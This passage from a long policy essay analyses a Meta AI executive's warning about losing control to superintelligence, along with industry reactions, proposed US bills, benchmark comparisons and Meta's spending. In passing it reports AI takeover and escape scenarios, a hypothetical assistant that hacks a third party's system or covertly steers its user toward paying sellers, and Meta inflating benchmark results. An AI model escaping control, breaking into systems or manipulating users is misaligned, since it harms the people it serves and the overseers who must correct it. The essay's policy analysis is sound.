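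Amodei's distinction addresses much of the Axios report, since driving and medical research are tasks. It does not address a gradual loss of control. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears such a loss more than killer robots. Harari imagines a world where nobody understands finance, politics or science anymore, even though no AI has formally replaced a government.

Amodei then criticized his competitors for repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans. The criticism fits Wang's essay quite well, because Wang asks for "greater agency" and does not name a system that Meta would decline to build. Meta can reply that it builds agents for individuals, but those agents also take over tasks from people, and Amodei admits only to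 automating tasks.

Mowshowitz thought the Axios report was uncharitable. He took its phrase "top AI executives" as largely a veiled reference to an argument that often comes from OpenAI, which would make Wang a minor participant in any campaign against Anthropic. He also traced the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. Connor Williams was less forgiving, arguing that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

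Mowshowitz's main criticism applies to every laboratory. He writes that most AI companies and their leaders know a handover is deeply unwanted, but that "they do not have a better solution". He says they talk about doing something democratic and hope that people, helped by wiser AIs, will work out the rest. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz praises an OpenAI post about keeping people in control, but concludes that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan". He expects strong pressure toward a handover once superintelligence exists.

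If he is right, opposing a handover does not set Meta apart from Anthropic. Both companies are developing ever more capable AI, and neither has shown how people would stay in charge of a superintelligence. Zuckerberg's idea of a balance of power among many agents is a substantive but incomplete answer to that problem.

It is also unclear how much Meta would gain from damage to Anthropic's reputation. A business that pays for Claude to write software is unlikely to switch to the Muse assistant because of a dispute about humanity's future. Meta might gain more if politicians came to distrust Anthropic or researchers preferred to work elsewhere. But Wang highly praised a proof found with Claude, which would be a strange choice if he meant to hurt Anthropic. He did not name the company, but anyone who followed the news knew whose model it was.

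### Alarm as a message to investors

Lichtenberg comes close to the investor argument by reporting the warning alongside a fall in technology stocks and Meta's capital spending. He notes that Wang posted during a weekend "when the AI bubble seemed to finally have popped", but does not claim that Wang wrote the essay to reassure the market. The Hindustan Times drew a different contrast in its headline, *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* (2026). The words "even as" invite suspicion but are not an accusation against Wang.

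A skeptic could reason that data centers pay off only if AI becomes valuable enough, soon enough, and that a rich company can pay to remove the obstacles Wang thought remained, such as plumbing and experimentation. Wang also suggested that little time was left when he wrote that humanity's actions "over the next year" would have great consequences. Investors who discount a boast might believe a warning, because companies seldom volunteer that their products could be dangerous.

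A small change in how likely investors think superintelligence is can change whether they fund a data center. An investor might expect a data center to return 60 cents per dollar if AI is an ordinary technology, and $10 per dollar if superintelligence arrives. If the investor puts the chance of superintelligence at 2 percent, the expected return is 79 cents per dollar and the data center is a bad investment, but at 5 percent the expected return is $1.07 and it is a good one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a company might benefit from persuading people that superintelligence is slightly more likely than they thought.

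However, the $10 would go mainly to whoever had the best AI, and Wang had just praised a rival's model. An investor who believed his essay had good reason to buy Anthropic's shares, which had gone on sale only days earlier. The argument works for Meta only if superintelligence would make all data centers more valuable, or if Meta can develop the best AI by spending enough.

Fear is also an odd way to sell AI. In November, Altman said that curing cancer but losing "all agency and control" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, because they fear it feeds a public and political backlash. She cites Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, who argued that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

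That backlash could make it harder to build the data centers that the warning supposedly helps to finance. Castro cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57 percent of Americans opposed the construction of a data center in their community, and only 14 percent were comfortable with one nearby. Many worried about electricity costs, which have nothing to do with superintelligence, but telling them that data centers may produce something nobody can control is unlikely to win their support. Wang also did not obviously try to excite investors in his follow-up post, where he pointed out that Meta had delayed its models for months.

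The investor argument is also in tension with the follower's-advantage argument. Investors pay for data centers because they expect rapid progress, whereas Meta benefits from restraint if the leader is speeding up alone. Zuckerberg's proposal about computing power could partly reconcile the two. If laboratories had to use most of their computing power to serve users, demand for data centers could stay high while self-improvement slowed. Meta would probably find such a rule easier to follow than competitors with fewer users would, so skeptics would do better to focus on this proposal than on the tone of Wang's essay.

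### Sincerity and self-interest

Wang could believe his warning even if it helps Meta. Teslo insisted that the expectations she heard in San Francisco were sincere, not "marketing hype". She was not writing about Wang, but her observation makes it less surprising that an AI executive would hold such views.

On the day Wang published his essay, Dan Williams (2026) argued in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be wrong to dismiss predictions of imminent superintelligence as the work of charlatans, since AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had recently gone further than Wang. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months and that he called for a pause. People without Meta's incentives have evidently reached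 conclusions like Wang's.

People at the leading company issue such warnings too, so being behind cannot explain all of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety work at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" A skeptic might answer that leading companies also benefit from alarm, for instance if it produces rules that keep newcomers out. But if every company gains from warning about AI, Meta's gain is weak evidence of whether Wang is sincere.

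A person's record is a better guide. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) contrasts Zuckerberg with Altman and Amodei, who had at least worried publicly about runaway AI since the 2010s, whether or not business interests have compromised them. Wang's record is shorter than theirs, but it began before his job at Meta, with *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Self-interest can also influence what a sincere person leaves out. Meta's commercial interests explain what Wang left out about Anthropic and about Meta's own plans better than they explain his fear of losing control.

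## The view that governments should act on the warning whatever its motive

Many people who reacted to the essay took it as one more insider's admission that AI is dangerous and wanted to know why the government had not stepped in. They did not ask what Meta stood to gain from it.

### Reactions from left and right

Lichtenberg reports that Favreau called it "f—ing madness". Kelly, on the right, was similarly alarmed and cited Wang's post alongside earlier warnings from Anthropic, a former head of alignment at OpenAI and Elon Musk. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, said that AI would take over many fields if people followed "the path of least resistance", and that the time to change course was now. Giella quotes the journalist Jemele Hill, who was reminded of a disaster movie in which a scientist warns of a meteor and everyone keeps making grocery lists.

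Within hours Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, shared the essay and wrote that Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She also asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of "the catastrophic consequences of inaction", a question featured prominently in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026). According to Faisal, Senator Cory Booker responded the same day by urging Congress to "rein in" the race toward self-improving AI.

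Ansari was an original co-sponsor of a bill to ban superintelligence, and in September she and 40 other representatives had urged President Trump to lead an international effort on AI safety. She could now cite Wang's essay in support of a position she already held. Booker's demand was closer to what Wang had written, since Wang doubted that people could control unconstrained self-improvement but did not ask for a ban. Kelly's reaction may matter more politically than either, because the ban's two sponsors come from the left of Congress and would need conservative support.

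### Why the motive might not matter

Senator Bernie Sanders had used the same argument before Wang wrote. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone before the decade is out. Common Dreams reported that Sanders responded by saying "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger. He later told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is "irresponsible" to let them make more advanced products, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

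The argument starts from the observation that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they believe them. For this reason, American courts admit some second-hand statements as evidence. An admission should be more persuasive the less likely the speaker would be to make it if it were false.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI companies are close to building something they can't control. Suppose also that an executive would publish a warning 30 percent of the time if the danger were real, but only 3 percent of the time if it were not, because a false alarm would hurt the company. By Bayes' rule, the warning multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the legislator's estimate to about 53 percent. If a false alarm would instead help the company, the executive might publish one 20 percent of the time. The warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises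 the estimate to about 14 percent. The figures are invented, but they show that a legislator who relies on Wang's word can't ignore his motive.

Warnings from several laboratories make this less of a problem. Anthropic argued in June that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A wish to catch up cannot explain that warning. But the warnings are not independent, so each additional one adds much less evidence than the first. Researchers at these companies read the same papers and move between the same employers, and Wang was responding to a result from Anthropic.

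The argument also rests on competition. If five companies each create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, together they create a chance of about 9.6 percent. If one of them stops, it gives up its AI business but lowers the chance only to 7.8 percent. Even an executive who sincerely fears catastrophe might therefore carry on, whereas a law that bound all five could remove the whole risk. Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the ban with Sanders, made a similar point about voluntary commitments, saying that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

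This part of the case does not depend on Wang's honesty. He reasoned from a published proof and the public progress of AI models rather than from inside knowledge, so legislators can ask experts whether he is right without trusting him. If he was exaggerating for commercial gain, that would be a reason to doubt that companies like his should judge their own safety. It would support outside inspection but not a ban, which makes sense only if the danger is real.

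### What the proposals would do to Meta

Congress had four main proposals for frontier AI before it in early December 2026, and none is law. The most drastic is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people at many tasks is a much lower standard than far surpassing the best of them in nearly every field. A good personal assistant might meet it, and Meta would have trouble arguing that its own does not, because it advertises the product as superintelligence.

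The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Meta's Muse models very probably exceed that threshold. A data center with 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach it in about 70 hours, and companies train their leading models for much longer. Since the pause applies to training, fine-tuning and release, Meta could not improve Muse Wonder Full or release a successor. After the pause, Meta would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before deploying it to the public.

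The other three proposals would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in force. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act of July. For Meta, the main difference between them is how they would affect what happens inside the laboratory.

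| Proposal | A new Muse model for the public | Self-improvement inside Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Frozen at first, then subject to a charter and approval | Prohibited |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test it, and the Commerce Secretary can block it | Tests before internal use, with possible limits on growth in capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Meta needs approval before release | No direct limit |
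| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations check it, without binding federal safety standards | No direct limit |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the danger Wang described. A rule about releases would not cover a system that improved itself in Meta's data centers before anyone outside saw it. The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict Zuckerberg's plan to let AI direct a substantial amount of computing power toward improving itself. But most of the measures would take 18 months to come into force, while Wang thought the next year would have great consequences, though the government would get emergency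 powers to halt a model almost immediately.

Casar also favors a shorter bill aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Such a bill could leave the Muse assistant unaffected and still stop the research that Zuckerberg considers necessary to keep up.

The proposals also differ on who would be held responsible for a failure. Sanders and Casar want up to 20 years in prison for individuals, who could include executives such as Wang, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the Muse assistant broke into a tea farm's ordering system while shopping for Wang, the farm might have a claim against Meta. The provision would probably not help Wang if the assistant secretly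 steered him toward sellers who paid Meta, because he is the user and not a third party.

Fines alone might not change Meta's plans, and the power to block a model would worry the company much more. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). A single violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million, or about 0.26 percent of $140 billion in capital spending.

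### Objections to the ban and to licensing

Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw current frontier models, going by its sponsors' own description of them. The bill prohibits superintelligence and any AI with even one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another listed trait.

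The objection is a convincing reading of the text. Meta might have to switch off the Muse assistant, not just stop improving it, if the model behind it showed one of the traits. Zuckerberg's plan to publish some models would also become dangerous for other people, since anyone who downloaded one would possess it. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, and that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it.

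Supporters could reply that the bill covers current models on purpose, because they want to stop today's frontier laboratories. That aim would justify a pause on further development better than it justifies criminal penalties for possession. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and Congress could narrow the list of traits while keeping the rest of the bill. The ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejects the bill's aim as well as its wording. It argues that banning advances in AI would mean giving up both medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families.

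Some groups that share Wang's fear also hesitate over a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". His organization had signed a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. People can therefore take the warning seriously without supporting the bill that Ansari supports.

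Another objection is that rules written around today's leaders can protect them from competition. Licensing has fixed costs, such as lawyers, tests and months of waiting, which a rich company can bear more easily than a new one. A pause might protect the leaders more directly. If Congress froze development while existing models stayed on sale, Anthropic could keep selling a better model than Meta's, and Meta could not legally release an improved one.

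The leaders may also try to write the rules. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under current law. He saw Anthropic's business interests in the text and feared that passing it would forestall stronger laws. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

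This is a good reason for Congress not to let companies draft the law, but it doesn't justify having no law. The original FRONTIER Act scaled its duties to the size of the developer, and one of its Republican sponsors said in a statement carried by Ripon Advance that it focused on a "handful of companies" (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That approach would spare small developers the heaviest costs, but not Meta, which can afford them.

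Informal control has its own risks for competition. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 in the summer at the government's request and released it broadly once the Trump administration agreed, according to the Center for American Progress. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a formal version of this practice. A published standard would at least hold Meta and its rivals to the same test, whereas private negotiation favors companies with better relationships with the White House.

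### Was the warning against Meta's interest?

The proposals give some reason to think so. Wang gave people who want to freeze his models a statement they can quote, and all four proposals would give officials a say over what Meta releases. He also put himself at legal risk, because recklessness in American criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk. If the ban became law and prosecutors accused Wang of violating it recklessly, his essay would make it hard for him to claim he did not know of the danger.

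But these costs depend on Congress acting. The ban had not cleared committee when Wang wrote, and President Trump favored American dominance in AI over a slowdown. Wang also limited the commercial risk to Meta by endorsing no bill, identifying no Meta system as unsafe, and, in his follow-up post, presenting the company's existing safety work as part of the answer. A limit on AI self-improvement might even help Meta, since it trails the leading AI developers.

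Wang could have taken a position that was worse for Meta. On 27 July Amodei had called for "mandatory safety testing", and a day later Zuckerberg made his case for giving everyone access, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). If Wang had backed compulsory tests that could delay a Muse model, he would have accepted a definite disadvantage for Meta, as Coxon accepted a definite loss for himself when he gave up his job.

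The essay therefore went only slightly against Meta's interest, and it should leave a legislator closer to the 14 percent in the earlier example than to the 53 percent. The case for regulation has better evidence. Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Casar presented their bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which acknowledged that their programs had escaped. Such an acknowledgment harms a company more than a general warning does, because it gives regulators a specific event to investigate.

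## How far Meta's models trailed those of its rivals

The Hindustan Times reported in a headline on 23 November that Muse models trailed rivals, but neither the headline nor the summary under it named a test, a score or a rival. Independent test results support the claim. On 22 November, Meta's best released model was at least 12 points behind the leader on a 100-point scale of general ability, probably a lag of two and a half to six months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had better models. Meta did much better in cheap models, some kinds of office work and popularity with consumers. Six weeks earlier, it had seemed almost level with the leaders.

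### How the Intelligence Index works

The best single measure is the Intelligence Index, which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis publishes. It is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmarks and their share of the Index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, routine jobs across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
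| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks at a command line (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research workflows (15%); CritPt v2, research-level physics (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, knowing facts and not inventing them (15%); HLE-Diamond, hard expert questions (10%) |

On FrontierCode, a change to a program scores zero if it fails any check that would stop the program's maintainer from accepting it. On AutomationBench-AA, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. AA-Briefcase compares models' work and gives each model a rating like a chess player's. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 to fit it into the Index. Claude Sonnet 5.5's October rating of 1,812 becomes 65.6 out of 100 and adds 9.8 points to its total.

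A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it does before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much. Comparisons between companies normally use the highest setting, though many people never pay for it.

Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks in its Index as models outgrow them. Sebastian Raschka (2026), who keeps a public gallery of language models, warns that scores from different versions of the Index may differ because the tests changed. Meta's first Muse Spark model scored 52 in April 2026 and 43 by July, although Meta had not altered it. Meta's models can therefore be compared with its rivals' only on scores from the same version.

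### From Llama 4 to Muse Wonder

Meta started its recovery from a very low point. In April 2025 it released two versions of Llama 4, Maverick, which scored 18 on the Index, and Scout, which scored 13 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Meta later admitted that it had boosted some of Llama 4's published benchmark results by testing special versions that it never released (Fortune, 2026). Llama 4's poor reception led to the 2025 overhaul, in which Meta bought its share of Scale AI and hired Wang.

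Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's division, came out on 8 April 2026. VentureBeat described it as Meta's return to the top five after a year's absence. Meta then released three improved versions by early September, each closer to the leader than the last. The July scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), and the August and September scores come from its *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

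| Date in 2026 | Meta's best model | Leading rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Muse Spark 1.1: 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 9 |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2: 57 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 6 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3: 62 | Claude Fable 5.1: 66 | 4 |
| 13 October | Muse Wonder Full: 56 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | 2 |
| 27 October, rebuilt Index | Muse Wonder Full: 50 at most | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | at least 8 |
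| 17 November | Muse Wonder Full: 50 at most | Claude Fable 5.2: at least 62 | at least 12 |

Meta's models compared best with its rivals' at the October launch. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Wonder Full scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and three points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. Forlini quotes Artificial Analysis as calling the two new models "a material jump in intelligence over previous Meta models", and Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had reached the frontier. That was a fair claim on 12 October, based on Chen's figures.

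### Why the gap reopened

Two weeks later Artificial Analysis rebuilt the Index. It reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Artificial Analysis lists Wonder Full as the best model on one benchmark, which shows it had tested the model. Wonder Full was not among the top six, so it can have scored no more than 50. The smaller Muse Wonder, which developers can build into their own products, scored 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

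Wonder Full's deficit to Claude Opus 5.5 grew from two points to at least eight because the tests changed, not because of a new model. GPT-6 Astra went from three points behind Wonder Full to at least seven ahead. The shift was even larger for Muse Spark 1.3. In early September, the version on general sale scored 61, the same as GPT-6 Astra. On the rebuilt Index, the stronger version scored 37, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.

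One explanation is that the old tests had become too easy. Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 94 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped in September because the best models had little room left to improve on it. When every strong model gets almost full marks, a benchmark can't show how much better the best one is. Another explanation is that developers train their models for public tests. To prevent this, Artificial Analysis had been moving toward private tests, which made up 60 percent of the rebuilt Index.

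Llama 4 gives people a reason to suspect Meta in particular of gaming benchmarks, but other models that trailed the leader also fell further behind on the rebuilt Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went from about three points behind the leader to 12. The new Index also leaves out some of Meta's strengths for reasons unrelated to gaming. It does not include Tau3-Bench Banking, on which Muse Spark 1.3 had ranked first among all models with 52 percent.

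Meta had anticipated the suspicion, and its announcement of Muse Wonder compared performance on tasks it had targeted in training with performance on tasks it had not. Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than expected from the trend for Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta attributed to a larger and stronger underlying model. This is weak evidence by itself because Meta chose both sets of tasks. However, Muse Wonder also scored seven points higher than Muse Spark 1.3 on the Index, which is mostly private, and this suggests that the progress was real.

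The harder, more private tests are probably the better guide to ability, so the November gap deserves more weight than the October one. But the gap changed so much between the two that a lead of two or three points means little. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first on the research group Epoch AI's index with 166, and Claude Fable 5.1 came second with 164. Artificial Analysis had put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

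New releases account for the rest of the gap. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 and five points above GPT-6 Astra, which gives it a score of 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Meta had released nothing stronger than Wonder Full by the time Wang wrote, so its deficit had grown by at least four more points.

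### The lag in months

Meta's lag is easier to interpret in time than in points. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 matched GPT-5.4, which was already available when Meta launched the first Muse Spark on 8 April, so Meta was at least three months behind OpenAI. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 matched GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by 10 July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The lag had shrunk to about eight weeks.

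On 22 November, Wonder Full had still not matched GPT-6 Astra on the rebuilt Index. Artificial Analysis had published that model's results on 3 September, so Meta was at least 80 days behind OpenAI. It was further behind Anthropic, which had the best model.

That is a lower bound, and estimating the full lag requires assuming a rate of improvement. OpenAI gained five points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in about 75 days. At that rate, 12 points would take six months. Meta gained seven points between Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, in 40 days. At that rate, 12 points would take ten weeks. I trust Meta's rate less, because Muse Wonder was a larger model and Meta can't move to a larger model every few weeks. Both estimates assume that Wonder Full scored exactly 50, and it may have scored less.

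A lag of this size makes the follower's-advantage argument more plausible than it was in mid-October. A company two points behind has little reason to want the leader restrained, since it may soon take the lead. By late November, Meta could reasonably be compared to the follower in the earlier example, which was three months behind.

### Where Meta was ahead

Meta's models looked better in its own benchmark table than in the Index. Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents, summarized the table in *Meta lance Muse Wonder et Muse Wonder Full* (2026). Muse Wonder Full came first in 6 of the 14 rows. On DeepSWE 1.1, a software engineering benchmark, it scored 79.0, against 74.2 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The table also included some bad results for Meta, such as Muse Wonder's 50.0 on ProgramBench, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70.5.

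Muse Wonder also had the best memory score, 85.6 on MemoryBench, about four points above Claude Opus 5.5. But MemoryBench is Meta's internal test, and Meta had not said how many questions it contains, as another automated site, The Stochastic Parrot (2026), pointed out in *Meta's Chart Has Muse Wonder 4.1 Points Ahead on Its Own Benchmark*. Meta had good reason to build such a test, since memory matters a great deal to a personal assistant, but it was also free to design it to suit its model.

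Independent testers also found Meta's models ahead on some tasks. Forlini reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, ranked Muse Wonder first on cybersecurity tasks and near the top on several other benchmarks. That was on 13 October, before Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out. In Artificial Analysis's October tests, Wonder Full was the best model at answering questions about long professional documents, meeting every criterion in 33 percent of its attempts. On AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out jobs in programs such as Gmail and Slack, Muse Wonder scored 68.1 percent, level with GPT-6 Astra but ten points behind Gemini 4 Argon.

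These are the tasks closest to what Meta sells. But AutomationBench-AA accounts for only 5 percent of the Index, and Muse Wonder was 13 points behind GPT-6 Astra overall, so it must have lost those points elsewhere. Coding, science and general knowledge make up three quarters of the Index and probably account for most of the deficit, although long office projects could explain some of it. In early September, however, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had roughly matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 67 on a separate coding index, with each model running in its own company's coding tool (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

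Meta was also competitive in cheap models. Muse Ember, which it released in November, scores 36, the same as Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost per task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and costs 98 cents per task, seven times as much as Muse Ember. Cheap models may matter more to Meta than the top of the ranking, because it wants to give billions of people a free assistant and could never afford to run the most expensive model for all of them.

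Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Index at a cost of $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 11 points higher at $1.27 per task. On the day Wang published his essay, the median score among models in Muse Wonder's price class was also 44.

### Mathematics and unreleased models

Wang judged progress in AI by a mathematical proof, and Meta had no mathematical result comparable to those from Anthropic and OpenAI. The gap can't be measured in months, because a company that hasn't reached a milestone could be weeks or years away from it.

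Benchmark results also suggest that Meta trailed its rivals, although few allow a direct comparison. OpenAI reported in its launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, and had already helped to solve open problems. On CritPt, Artificial Analysis's test of physics reasoning, the version of Muse Spark 1.3 on general sale scored 26 percent in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 72 percent on a revised version of the test in October, even though Artificial Analysis had removed the 30 problems that the best models always solved. Without a score for Wonder Full on the revised test, it is unclear how much of this gap Meta had closed.

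Meta may not have tried to find such a proof. It designed its models for personal and professional agents, and finding a famous proof can take a lot of computing power and the attention of an expert such as Alpöge. But Wang treated the proof as a sign that models could automate AI research, so by his reasoning Meta was furthest behind in the most important ability.

Public rankings also leave out models that companies have built but not released. Wang said in his follow-up post that Meta had held back its Muse models for months over safety concerns. If so, Meta's engineers had those models well before outsiders could test them, and the release dates make the company look slower than it was. The same applies to its rivals, since OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only tests of both companies' models before release could show whether the gap between them was larger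 or smaller than the public one.

### Open weights

Meta was once the leading American publisher of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It abandoned that practice with Muse Spark, then returned to it in August 2026 with a smaller model, Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Muse Glimmer's license places almost no restrictions on commercial use, unlike the licenses for the Llama models, and gave the model the same openness score as several Chinese models.

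Meta did not regain the lead by releasing open-weight models. In mid-October the best American open-weight model was Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which then scored 26 on the Index, so Muse Glimmer could not have scored higher. By 9 November Artificial Analysis was also covering a newer model, Muse Spark Open, in a separate ranking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 46 on the rebuilt Index in October, before Moonshot AI had published the model's weights. Muse Wonder, the best model Meta sold to outside developers, scored 44, slightly below a model those developers would be able to download for free. This comparison is arguably more embarrassing for Meta than the one with Claude Fable 5.2.

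### Popularity with consumers

Meta's clearest success was the Muse assistant, which reached the top of Apple's App Store chart after its release in September. Forlini reports that this pushed OpenAI to unveil a rival product, Dots. Bill Nguyen, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur she interviewed, said Meta had caught up "way faster than I thought" and might win the consumer race.

The assistant reached the top of the chart before Muse Wonder existed as a product. In October Meta was still promising that the new model would soon power parts of the Muse assistant, starting with subscribers. People evidently chose the assistant for reasons other than having the most capable model, such as its price, its design and the apps that Meta could use to promote it. The chart reflects recent downloads, and people often abandon apps after downloading them.

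### Whether the lag weakens the warning

Wang argued from a proof that a rival's model had helped to find, and that proof is just as strong wherever Meta ranks. The Hindustan Times headline implies that a company with weaker models is in a poor position to announce superintelligence, which would be a good objection if Wang had claimed that Meta was about to build it.

The lag reduces what Wang can add as an insider. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI have watched the strongest models work on AI research and can say how much help the models needed. Wang had weaker models to observe, at least among those Meta had released. His statement that the problems of making AI more capable "are likely solved" must therefore rest mostly on what other companies have published, or on unreleased work at Meta that he did not describe.

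A lag of a few months makes the danger less worrying only if the leaders stop. Meta will probably soon be building the systems Wang warned about, even if it still trails its rivals. If it is six months behind, it will have models like Claude Fable 5.2 by about May 2027, within the year that Wang considered so important. By then several companies, and later anyone who can run an open-weight model, may have abilities that only Anthropic and OpenAI had in November. Meta was already level or ahead in some areas that matter for safety, since Vals ranked its model first on cybersecurity.

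## What Meta spends on AI and what it earns from it

Advertising has paid for most of Meta's attempt to catch up in AI. In the first nine months of 2026, Meta generated $96.9 billion in cash from its operations and spent $85.8 billion on capital projects. But by the third quarter it was spending more than it took in and planning to sell a large amount of new stock. The argument that Wang's warning helped Meta with investors is therefore stronger for money it still had to raise than for money it had already spent.

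### The accounts for 2026

In the quarter that ended on 30 September, Meta's revenue was $64.60 billion, 26 percent more than a year earlier. Advertising accounted for $63.06 billion, or 97.6 percent, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Everything else Meta sells, from headsets to AI subscriptions, brought in $1.54 billion.

Operating profit fell 37 percent to $12.99 billion, mainly because Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health. Without the charge, operating profit would have risen 11 percent to $22.88 billion, but costs would still have grown faster than sales.

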